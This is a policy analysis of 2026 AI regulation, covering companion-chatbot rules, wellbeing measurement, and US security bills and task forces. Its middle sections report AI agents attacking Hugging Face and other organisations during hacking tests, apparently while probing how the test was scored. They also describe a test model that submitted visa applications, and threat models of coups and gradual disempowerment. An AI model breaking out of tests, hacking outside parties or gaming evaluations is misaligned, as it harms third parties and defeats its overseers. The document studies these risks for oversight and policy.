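| China's interim measures | Public services offering continuing emotional interaction, for users of all ages | No virtual partners or relatives for minors; no induced dependence; reminders every two hours; easy exit | Safety assessments, suspension and fines of up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) | In force since 15 July 2026 |

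These rules would have different effects on a 15-year-old girl who talks to a virtual boyfriend for three hours every night. The 2025 California law required the company only to remind her to take a break after three hours. Adam's Law would stop her after one hour unless a parent had changed the setting. The GUARD Act would end her access to companions. In China, the company couldn't offer her a virtual boyfriend, but she could use other characters in a restricted mode for minors. She wouldn't need parental consent for that mode, as children under 14 do.

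A 70-year-old widower with the same habit would get less protection in America. California's 2025 law requires disclosure and crisis referrals but sets no time limit for adults. But if a company avoided checking ages by applying the child settings to everyone, he might be cut off after an hour until it knew he was an adult. The GUARD Act would require him to prove his age and the chatbot to tell him it was not human. Under the Chinese rules, he would get a reminder every two hours and a prominent warning if he showed signs of dependence. If his life appeared to be in danger, the company would have to intervene and call his emergency contact.

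The Chinese rules had quick and sometimes harsh effects. Around the July deadline, ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen shut down user-created characters with about ten days' notice. Some users lost characters modelled on dead relatives. ByteDance directed users to its companion app, Maoxiang, and smaller apps kept running, so some people may have switched apps. Just Security reports that children can also get round identity checks by registering with an adult's details.

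The maximum fine is tiny compared with the market, which industry estimates put at 50 billion yuan in 2025. Regulators' power to suspend a service matters more, as does the duty of app stores to check that a companion app has completed its safety assessment. That assessment has no separate category for emotional dependence, although preventing it is one of the main purposes of the rules.

In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, a paper on regulating these services more precisely, the Chinese scholars Dong and Wang (2026) criticise the definitions and the use of a single criterion to identify vulnerable groups. They propose also considering users' mental condition. This could protect a depressed 30-year-old whom age-based rules miss, but companies would have to collect or infer highly sensitive information about their customers.

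### Purpose and a say in decisions

If AI took over most work, people might have enough money and still live badly. Some evidence comes from a field experiment in Bangladesh, in which Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues assigned 745 Rohingya refugees to paid work, similar payments without work, or much smaller payments for comparison. The work improved mental wellbeing considerably more than the cash alone did, and about two-thirds of those employed were willing to keep working for a week without pay.

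The refugees lived in a camp with few other things to do, so the result may not apply to retired people with hobbies and friends. The result suggests that work gives people with few alternatives benefits that a monthly payment doesn't. Public jobs in care or community work would fit this finding better than a basic income, while a shorter working week could let more people keep a job. Supporters of basic income can reply that the benefit comes from having something worthwhile to do with other people, and that clubs, volunteering and study can provide this too.

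Workers also care about who decides how AI changes their jobs. In 2023 Hollywood screenwriters struck for nearly five months and won a contract that limits how studios can use AI. Writers may use it if the company consents, but studios can't force them to. Studios must also tell writers when material given to them came from AI. The union could win these terms because studios still needed writers, and workers whom AI can fully replace have less bargaining power.

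Jan Kulveit and colleagues extended this reasoning to citizens in *Gradual Disempowerment*, a January 2025 paper. Governments depend on citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies, and so have a reason to listen to them. If AI supplied the revenue, staff and soldiers, citizens could keep their formal rights and still lose influence.

In April 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research group, described a faster danger, that AI could help a leader seize power. Today such a leader needs soldiers and officials to obey, and some may refuse. AI systems loyal to one person could replace them. The researchers proposed building AI that refuses to help with coups, checking models for secret loyalties and giving several branches of government access to strong AI. A legislature with its own systems could better examine what the president's systems were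 doing. But each copy of a powerful model gives thieves another target, so wider access could conflict with the strict security that defence planners want.

### Measuring flourishing

The Global Flourishing Study, led by researchers at Harvard and Baylor universities, surveys more than 200,000 people in 22 countries and territories and aims to follow them for five years. Its main index covers six areas: happiness and life satisfaction, mental and physical health, meaning and purpose, character and virtue, close relationships, and financial and material security. Participants answer two questions about each area on a scale from 0 to 10, and the researchers average the 12 answers.

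In the first results, published in 2025, Indonesia scored highest and Japan lowest. Several rich countries scored well on financial security but less well on meaning, which is some evidence that abundance and purpose don't always go together. People in different countries may use the scale differently, though, so changes within one country over time are probably more informative than the ranking.

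The *AI and Flourishing Initiative* at Harvard's Human Flourishing Program is studying AI's effects under six dimensions of its own. It starts from the view that human values and institutions shape technology, rather than technology simply following its own logic. If so, policy can influence flourishing, but an agency would still need a way to measure its success.

The national average would be a poor target. Suppose 2 per cent of American adults used companion chatbots heavily and each lost a full point on the 10-point index. The average would fall by only 0.02 points. Two separate surveys of 38,000 people, roughly the size of the study's American sample, would have a margin of error of about 0.03 points on the change between them if individual scores typically vary by about 2 points. The agency could therefore miss serious harm to some five million people. Following the same individuals,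 as the study does, would help, but researchers would also need to record who used the chatbots and rule out other causes.

A target could also distort behaviour. A company that had to raise its users' wellbeing scores might build a chatbot that flattered them before each survey, and an agency might favour the group whose answers were easiest to improve.

Measures of wellbeing are more useful for comparing policies than as targets for government. Since 2021 British Treasury guidance has let officials value one extra point of life satisfaction, for one person for one year, at about £13,000 in 2019 prices. If a trial showed that time limits on chatbot use raised satisfaction by 0.1 points among 100,000 users for a year, the benefit would be worth 0.1 × 100,000 × £13,000, or £130 million. Officials could weigh that against the cost to companies and the loss to users who wanted to keep talking.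 An American agency could do a similar calculation without making it the government's job to raise everyone's score.

### Who decides what living well means

Critics object that "flourishing" is broad enough to justify almost any policy. A legislator could cite it to subsidise companion apps because they comfort lonely people, or to ban them because they may replace friends. A court would have little basis for deciding which law better promoted flourishing.

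The term "human flourishing" can also give a government an excuse to impose its own idea of a good life. The Chinese rules combine protecting users with imposing such an idea. Article 8 prohibits encouraging suicide and inducing emotional dependence, according to City-Yuwa's full translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). It also prohibits content that conflicts with "core socialist values", promotes "historical nihilism" (the Communist Party's term for challenges to its account of history) or involves illegal religious activity. To avoid trouble, a company might stop its chatbots from discussing faith or politics with anyone.

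Defenders of flourishing as a policy aim reply that a law can protect the conditions for living well and leave people to choose how to live. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum make a similar distinction in their work on capabilities, which are the things people are actually able to do and be. On this view, for example, a government should make sure people can have friendships but not require them to be sociable.

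The rules on AI companions pass this test to different degrees. China's Article 19 requires a service to stop promptly when a user asks to leave, and forbids the company to obstruct the user by prolonging the conversation. This protects users' choices whatever they think of AI companions. California's time limits steer children towards less use but let parents decide otherwise. The GUARD Act substitutes the government's judgment for the parents'. Its supporters would argue that many parents don't know what these products do.

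China's ban on excessive catering is harder to apply neutrally because, as Just Security observes, the same behavior can be harmless comfort for one person and lead to dependency in another. American lawmakers who copied it would also have to contend with the First Amendment's protection of speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, in a lawsuit over another teenager's death, declined at an early stage to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech, but higher courts have not settled the question. Rules on disclosure, exit and default settings would probably be easier to defend than rules on how affectionate a chatbot may be.

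## June to September 2026: security incidents and the bills that followed

Until the summer of 2026, governments had dealt with loss of control over AI mostly in exercises about fictional crises. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked another company, which gave Congress a real case to consider. By then, lawmakers had already drafted most of the requirements in their main bills.

### The June memorandum

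President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June, five weeks before the attack. It directs the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, use models from many suppliers, make sure people can control the systems, and hold commanders responsible for lawful use. It replaced a Biden memorandum of October 2024.

Officials had 90 days, until 3 September, to:

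- update the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which they must then review every year
- write rules for governing AI in national security systems
- issue a classified annex
- plan secure computing centres and a range for testing AI

They had 120 days, until 3 October, to:

- change procurement so that staff get the most advanced models quickly
- form partnerships with willing companies to protect their models from theft
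- agree on standard testing methods and a joint strategy for AI risks
- start building a reserve of AI experts from outside government

The memorandum also says that no supplier may be able to disable or materially change a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. The Pentagon and Anthropic had a dispute over contract terms in February, as Basumallik and colleagues note. Commanders have good reason to fear that a supplier could switch off a system during an operation. But the supplier may be the first to find a dangerous fault, and it would then have to persuade officials before withdrawing the model.

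Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant waivers of up to a year. Those policies include respect for civil liberties. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, dismisses this as "lip service".

The published text hardly deals with accidents at private laboratories. It defines "AI incident response", but none of its orders uses the term. It helps companies mainly against foreign theft, and it does not require developers to tell the government when their AI agents have attacked somebody. The classified annex may go further.

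Three days earlier, Trump had signed an executive order setting up a voluntary scheme to assess the cyber capabilities of frontier models, according to Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026). Developers can submit a new model for a 30-day review, but the scheme leaves out open models, which anyone can download and adapt. A review before release also can't prevent harm while a company is still testing a model or using it internally.

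### What happened in July

The agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools for other developers, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out during a test of their hacking ability, and said so publicly the next day. METR, which investigated independently, reported on 26 August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. METR said they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

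On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during security evaluations going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. Malicious software from one of the models had run on 15 systems. Reuters reported in September that the company had disclosed a fourth incident. OpenAI's agents also probed US government websites over the summer, according to the Associated Press, and another incident involved the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

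No federal law specific to AI set a deadline for reporting such incidents to the government. A deadline would have made little difference in OpenAI's case, because the company disclosed that its agents were responsible within about a day of discovering it. The discovery took at least a week, so a duty to monitor its own tests might have helped much more. Anthropic's disclosure came more than three months after the earliest breach, so a reporting deadline could have mattered if the company knew much sooner than it told anyone.

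### The call to slow down

An open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", followed the attack. Fist, Khan and colleagues describe it in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* as a call by AI company employees for governments to pace frontier development. The New York Times reporters Sanger and Volz report in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers* that more than 1,300 computer scientists asked the industry to slow down and the government to step in, apparently in the same letter. In September an Anthropic engineer, Jacob Coxon, publicly resigned over the speed of development. Dario Amodei then published an essay calling for a global slowdown, which Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported.

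Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the risk of mass extinction over the next decade above 10 per cent. That is one expert's judgment, and there is no record of similar events to check it against. Even a much lower risk would justify some preparation, since governments spend heavily on less likely disasters.

Trump disagreed. When he was asked on 10 September whether he had any concerns about AI causing human extinction, he said no, and that his worry was losing to China. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, called Coxon's warnings a coordinated media operation. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, blamed the cybersecurity industry for stirring up fear. Nvidia sells the chips that developers train on, so a slowdown would cost it money.

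Former officials told Sanger and Volz that some officials wanted to do more but were afraid of getting ahead of the president. Michael Garcia, who worked on policy at the government's cybersecurity agency until June, said the administration had changed or dropped possible policies because technology executives phoned Trump to complain about them. Congress had difficulty because no committee is the obvious one to lead on AI, which concerns jobs, the armed forces and much else.

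### The AI Incident Reporting Act

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, had introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) on 25 June, more than two weeks before the attack. The Commerce Department would decide which models and developers it covers, based on capability or other thresholds. A covered developer would then have seven days to report any of the following:

- behaviour that indicates a model is trying to evade oversight, deceive its operators or resist being shut down
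- theft of model weights, or an attempt with a credible chance of success
- abilities that could materially help with serious cyberattacks or with weapons of mass destruction
- evidence that a model can, "when unprompted", speed up or automate AI research in ways that could seriously affect national security or public safety
- near misses, in which serious harm was likely and only luck or somebody else's conduct prevented it

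The department would tell congressional leaders within 48 hours about any report of an imminent or continuing danger, and within 30 days about any supplemental report a developer sends as it learns more. Moran presented the bill as an early-warning mechanism, according to PYMNTS.

The near-miss rule is the most useful part because officials could learn about weak safeguards before anyone was hurt. A developer would have to report an agent that reached a hospital's network and failed only because the hospital happened to be replacing its computers that day, but not one that the developer's own safeguards had stopped.

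The words "when unprompted" could greatly weaken the rule on automated AI R&D. Researchers normally tell a model what to work on, so a company whose models did most of its research on instruction could argue that it had nothing to report, although that is what worries many of the rule's supporters.

Another exception covers bad behaviour in tests, but only if the test was designed to bring out that behaviour, the model is not in production use, and the behaviour doesn't indicate what the model would do once deployed. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, but presumably not to bring out attacks on outside companies, so the Hugging Face attack would probably have been reportable.

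The bill protects companies that report. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer that sent it, and no government could use the information to regulate that developer. Prosecutors and victims could still rely on evidence they found independently. Officials could also use a report to prevent a danger, but it is unclear where preventing a danger ends and regulating the company that causes it begins. Failing to report could cost a developer up to $2 million a day.

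### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the broader *FRONTIER Act* (2026) on 23 July. It groups developers into tiers by size, and each tier adds duties to those of the tier below.

| Developer | Size | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations | A public report on each new model; incident reports |
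| Large frontier | Also has over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | A public risk framework; a yearly outside audit; registration; confidential reports on internal use |
| Very large frontier | Also has over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

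A large developer must explain in its public framework how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, and how it then decides whether to release the model or use it internally. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, including help with weapons, autonomous cyberattacks and a model's escape from control.

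The confidential reports cover the period when a company is using a model but has not released it, which many laws miss. The developer would send a new Under Secretary of Commerce "a summary of an assessment" of catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months. The developer makes the assessment and writes the summary, so an official would need further evidence to check a doubtful claim. For the largest companies, the licensed verifier could supply that evidence, because the bill gives verifiers access to unredacted records and also covers internal use.

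Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has happened, and must tell law enforcement within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Four things count:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or alteration
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model
- a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to bring this out, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

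The bill does not define "loss of control." A forum post, *Congress moves at tech pace*, reads the phrase as covering every model that breaks out of its testing environment, whether or not it causes harm. On that reading, OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face attack. A company's lawyers might argue for a narrower reading. Commenting on a different proposal that uses the same phrase, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points to a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed that law, officials still had no settled definition of a reportable incident.

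The standard for verifiers is also hard to apply. They must judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, which is an expected loss of $1 billion. If its expected benefits are $5 billion, it passes, even if the people who would suffer the damage get few of the benefits. Nobody can measure a probability of 1 in 1,000 for an event that has never happened, so two competent verifiers could make estimates that differ by a factor of ten and reach opposite conclusions.

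The bill lets officials raise its computing threshold but not lower it. If better methods let developers train an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computing power, Congress would have to change the law to cover that model.

### Power to stop a model

The Commerce Secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, within limits described in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only with a new finding. The developer could demand a fast hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Disobeying an order could cost up to $10 million a day.

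This is much closer to a power to contain a rogue system than the June memorandum is, and the time limits and court review guard against abuse. It would also be the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model on those grounds, so a president could not avoid the limits by using an older power.

But the threshold for suspending agents is high. The attack on Hugging Face caused no known deaths and, as far as the public record shows, nothing near $1 billion in damage, so the Secretary could have suspended the agents only by finding that a far worse incident was impending. According to the forum post, the government could see a lot but act only on large events.

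### What the incidents changed

Most of the FRONTIER Act's provisions predate the attack, as the dates on the documents show, but some supporters presented the Act as a response to it. In the sponsors' announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Representative Erin Houchin cites a system that had broken out of its testing environment that week.

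| Provision | Earlier version or first known date | A response to the incidents? |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and confidential summaries on internal use | California's law of 2025 | No |
| Public framework and outside audits | Obernolte and Trahan's discussion draft of 2 June | No |
| Seven-day reports, including near misses | Moran's bill, in a text of 23 June | No |
| Emergency orders | Sponsors' summary, in a file dated 21 July | Probably not |
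| Containment rules | A call for new wording in August | Yes |

The draft of 2 June was the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which was much longer and also covered workers, cybersecurity and research. The proposal for emergency orders is harder to date. The sponsors' summary described the orders on the day OpenAI admitted its part in the attack, so the sponsors had almost no time to devise them in response to that admission, but Hugging Face had disclosed the attack five days earlier.

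Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, wanted to add wording on containment to the bill because of the attack, and he wanted a committee vote in September (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). The bill was still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 9 September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*.

The June draft would have barred developers from retaliating against whistleblowers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), but July's FRONTIER Act has no such protection. It lets any member of the public, presumably including employees, report an incident confidentially. But Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations of the Act itself. An employee may be the only person outside management who knows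 that a quarterly summary is incomplete.

Other bills would go beyond reporting. Law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists two that would let victims sue over hacking by AI agents: the AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, and Trahan's CLAIM Act. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the technical means to shut down their systems. Liability gives a company a reason to monitor its tests even when no official is watching, so it addresses the delay at OpenAI better than a reporting deadline does. It works less well for a disaster so large that the company could not pay for the damage.

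### Two budgets for CAISI

Obernolte's June draft bill would authorise $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 for CAISI, the government's testing centre, according to FedScoop. Reports citing that figure refer to the draft, not to H.R. 9363, a different Obernolte bill that the House Science Committee approved without opposition in June. H.R. 9363 would put the centre into law, rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Both amounts exceed the $10 million or less that Congress provided for 2026, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

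Obernolte had offered an amendment to raise the committee's figure to $100 million, then withdrew it because he thought nobody could yet know what the centre would need. The day after OpenAI's disclosure, he told a hearing that the centre probably needed close to $100 million and that the attack made its work more urgent. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, agreed the centre could use more money but named no sum. He said the testing experts it needs could easily earn more in private companies. If each expert cost $400,000 a year in pay and overheads, $20 million would employ 50 of them and $100 million would employ 250.

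Also in June, the committee told the centre to assess trends in autonomous AI research and development, in an amendment that the House Science Committee records as passing by voice vote.

### State laws and preemption

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier models. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a risk framework and to send incident reports and confidential summaries about internal use to the state's emergency services office. Its wording, in Counsel Stack's copy, closely resembles the FRONTIER Act's. SB 53 allows 15 days for most incident reports. As enacted, it counts loss of control only when somebody is killed or injured, so it might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors describe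 Illinois's SB 315 as closely related to the California and New York laws.

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reports, but they could still protect children and regulate how people use AI. A single rule is easier for companies to follow, and the federal definition of an incident is broader than California's. But Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that states would lose their powers at once, while the federal system of verifiers would take years to build. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, the Under Secretary would have until the end of June to write the licensing rules. Even if a verifier got its licence that day, the largest developers would have another year to hire one, so the first assessments might not begin until mid-2028.

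### Recommendations meant to be low-regret

Tim Fist, Saif Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress looked for low-regret ways to prepare for automated AI R&D. They thought the evidence pointed to rapid progress towards full automation, but were less sure how much this would speed up AI development or how dangerous it would be. They doubted whether slowing development would do more good than harm. If slowing it became necessary, they would first set thresholds for dangerous automation, then give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research into safety work and wider use of existing AI.

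They judge any measure by five criteria:

- It targets only development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
- It slows the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speeds it up.
- It costs little, or brings clear benefits, even if automated AI R&D and its risks prove unlikely.
- It doesn't systematically put more cautious laboratories and countries at a disadvantage.
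- It doesn't create a regulator that somebody is likely to misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies.

Their 23 recommendations fall into seven areas: transparency, government capacity, risk management, ways to verify agreements, resilience to disruption, competition with China, and diplomacy. The list is broader than the security bills but has no separate area for workers' incomes.

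Compulsory incident reporting, part of their second recommendation, passes the test easily. It concerns serious failures, delays no product, and would have been useful in July 2026 whatever happens to automated research. It applies to all companies, and although a careful one might look harder for incidents and report more of them, confidentiality limits the damage to its reputation. An office that receives reports is also difficult to use against small firms. Licensing auditors gives officials more power, so that part of the FRONTIER Act deserves closer scrutiny under the fifth criterion.

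The first recommendation is more doubtful, although it is only voluntary. It asks AI companies to publish information about how AI improves and how much of their research they have automated. This would help outside researchers and require no new regulator. There is also a precedent, since OpenAI published detailed information about GPT-3's design and training in 2020. But much of the information requested concerns ordinary progress rather than dangerous work, so the recommendation fits the first criterion poorly. The fourth criterion is a bigger problem, because a company that publishes when its rivals don't helps them and gets nothing in return.

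Fist and colleagues would keep some breakthroughs secret, but they reply that leading American and Chinese companies probably already know most of the technical measures. They suggest that industry bodies could help establish a common norm. Their reply is plausible for old methods, but the latest results are the most useful to policymakers and the most valuable to competitors. Anthropic's redactions from METR's assessment suggest that voluntary openness is likely to be limited.

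### The case against new mandates

Trump objects that China will take the lead if the United States slows down. This is a weak objection to incident reports, which take staff time but don't stop research. It is a stronger objection to emergency orders, because a provisional order followed by a final one could last 135 days, longer than the two or three months by which some observers think American models lead. But an order would normally affect only one developer, and its American competitors could carry on. The Secretary could also restrict just one use of a model.

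The FRONTIER Act covers any developer in interstate or foreign commerce, which on paper includes a Chinese company that offers its model to Americans, but the Commerce Department would find it far harder to inspect how that company uses its models internally, or to collect a fine, than with an American company. That difficulty is a reason to seek agreements with other governments. It doesn't make information about American laboratories less valuable, because American companies ran the agents in the attacks disclosed that summer.

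Opponents also warn that regulation protects big companies, which can afford lawyers and auditors. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports a warning from the trade group NetChoice that the June draft's audits and data-sharing could put entrepreneurs' trade secrets at risk. The FRONTIER Act's size limits address much of this concern. A yearly audit costing $2 million would be 0.6 per cent of the annual AI spending of a company that had just reached the large tier, and most start-ups would have no duties. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor, supports the bill for that reason.

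Large companies could still gain an advantage through the content of the rules. The bill requires developers to build widely accepted industry practices into their frameworks, and the biggest laboratories largely determine what those practices are. A newcomer with a safer but unfamiliar method might have to justify it to a verifier trained in its rivals' methods. To limit this, the bill requires verifiers to be independent of the industry and directs Congress's auditors to report on that independence every year. If the reports showed that the industry had captured its verifiers, Congress would still have to act on them.

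## September to December 2026: the White House accord, the task force and a new Congress

President Trump met the heads of AI companies at the White House on 29 September 2026, and they signed an accord that resembles parts of the FRONTIER Act, which Congress had not passed. The accord has no legal force. Five weeks later, voters gave Democrats large majorities in the next Congress, which could try to turn the companies' promises into law, though the president might veto the bill.

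### The White House accord

Trump signed with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX, according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the four commitments. Each company promised to:

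- monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and make sure they don't break into computer systems
- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems
- have an independent auditor or evaluator assess the controls
- put an independent committee of its board in charge of overseeing this work

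Including training makes sense because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, not while serving customers. But the auditors report to the company's own board, and none of the four commitments requires anyone to tell the government or the public what the auditors find. The accord sets no penalty for a company that breaks its promises. Trump called it "morally binding", and according to its text, "it may make sense to codify these steps" later.

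American companies already have similar layers of control over their accounts, but the law requires them. After fraud brought down the energy company Enron, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act makes the heads of listed companies certify their accounts, requires independent audit committees, and created a board to inspect the auditors. Under the accord, nobody inspects the AI auditors, who may hesitate to criticise the companies that pay them.

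President Biden's voluntary commitments of 2023 are the closest precedent. Companies promised to test their models and share information, and they made some progress on testing and cybersecurity but less on publicly reporting what their models could do. After the 2024 election, reporters asked 16 signatories whether they would keep their promises, and only some clearly said yes, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment.

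Trump's accord now has deadlines. On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met representatives of the six companies and agreed the dates below, CNA (2026) reported.

| Commitment | Date | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team | 31 December 2026 | Whether the company announces one |
| Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | Who the auditor is, if the company names it |
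| Announce a process for putting controls in place | 31 December 2026 | The announcement |
| Have minimum internal standards | 31 January 2027 | Little, unless the company publishes them |
| Hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | 31 January 2027, as an aim | Little, unless the company reports on the meeting |

The companies had only four weeks to hire auditors, who might then have no minimum standards to audit against for another month. The Pentagon's committee on future AI must report to Congress by the same January date.

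Officials and companies also repeated the government's assessment that AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". In 2025, Los Alamos scientists had given code-breaking as an example of a surprise that AI might produce, so governments would have good reason to want early warning of such discoveries.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on social media on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. He previously chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office. Kupor was formerly a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture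 capital firm that invests in AI. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

Politico obtained the group's charter, which N1's *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju* summarises. The charter gives the force three main jobs:

- recommend how the government and companies can better prepare for threats to the country and respond to them
- report on AI's risks, including threats to civil liberties, cybersecurity, standards for advanced models and the possible effects of too much regulation
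- review how AI laboratories notify the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways round a model's safeguards), and recommend better responses

The work covers finance, energy, transport, agriculture and emergency services, with particular attention to biological threats and the water supply. Members come from across the government, including the National Security Agency and the Department of Health and Human Services. Former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, provide outside advice.

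The force adopted the charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The charter limits the force to 120 days, which end around 12 February 2027, though Wiles can extend its work or pass it to another agency. At the meeting, the members discussed no new laws or rules but agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, on biosecurity and technology with both civilian and military uses, and on "model control and accountability".

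Michael will build a system for laboratories to give the government early warning of breaches and other problems. Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, will run a working group on the accord. The task force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or a failure to take responsibility.

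The White House has not disclosed a budget for the force, and Congress has given it no powers of its own, though its leaders can still use those of their agencies. The FTC, for instance, can act against deceptive business practices, so a company that falsely claimed to have done an audit might face an investigation. The Pentagon can set conditions for its suppliers. But none of the four leaders runs an agency with clear power to halt a dangerous training run. Senator Mark Warner welcomed Clayton's appointment but complained that nobody knew what authority he would have, or whether he would review the most advanced models, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*.

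According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the charter also proposes examining whether laboratories should be legally required to report breaches, hacks and attempts to bypass their safeguards. If the force recommended this, the administration would move much closer to the FRONTIER Act, at least on incident reporting.

On the day he signed the accord, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in most official documents. STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026) notes that Executive Order 14434 does not establish a new technical definition. The new term could confuse the debate in Congress, where a bill to ban "superintelligence" uses the word for a much narrower group of systems.

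### What the charter leaves out

Security takes up most of the charter, including attacks that AI makes easier and notification by laboratories. The science advisers' section on model control could also cover rogue systems. Human flourishing appears mainly as civil liberties. In his announcement, Trump also promised to "improve the lives" of all Americans and said the task force would consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). In 2025, the Future of Life Institute had asked for a council of religious communities. Consultation is weaker because the task force can choose whom to hear and when.

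The charter largely leaves out work and income. Its main tasks do not include helping people who lose work to AI, and none of the four leaders is a labour official. Kupor's office is responsible for the federal government's staff, not the wider job market.

In a commentary in Mint, Glenn Hubbard and Luke Pardue call the task force's remit "a fine starting place" but want the government to give as much attention to retraining, support for displaced workers and coordination with business. They think the task force would be a natural place to organise this, much as the Committee for Economic Development helped plan the return to a peacetime economy after the Second World War.

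Hubbard and Pardue propose giving community colleges more money and expanding the earned-income tax credit, which adds to the income of low-paid workers. They also want companies to train their current staff for new roles, as AT&T did in its Workforce 2020 programme. Like wage insurance, the tax credit would help only people who found work.

Hubbard and Pardue's political argument applies even if the government's only aim is to stay ahead of China. Trade with China lowered prices, but the failure to help the workers it displaced led to a lasting backlash against globalisation. They see opposition to data centres as a possible sign that AI faces the same reaction. Some of that opposition has other causes, such as higher electricity bills, that better benefits for workers would not address.

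A group led by an intelligence chief for 120 days may be poorly suited to designing those benefits, but it could still ask the Labor Department to prepare them or cover jobs in its risk report.

### Prosecutors and the channel to Beijing

The Justice Department set up its own Super Intelligence Task Force in a memorandum of 13 October, which it made public on 5 November. Novak, in *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This*, names Stanley Woodward and Stephen Weiss as its heads. The National Law Review (2026) lists six functions:

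- organise criminal and civil enforcement involving AI
- prevent conflicts between investigations in different offices
- recommend enforcement priorities
- act as the department's main contact for the Super Intelligence Force
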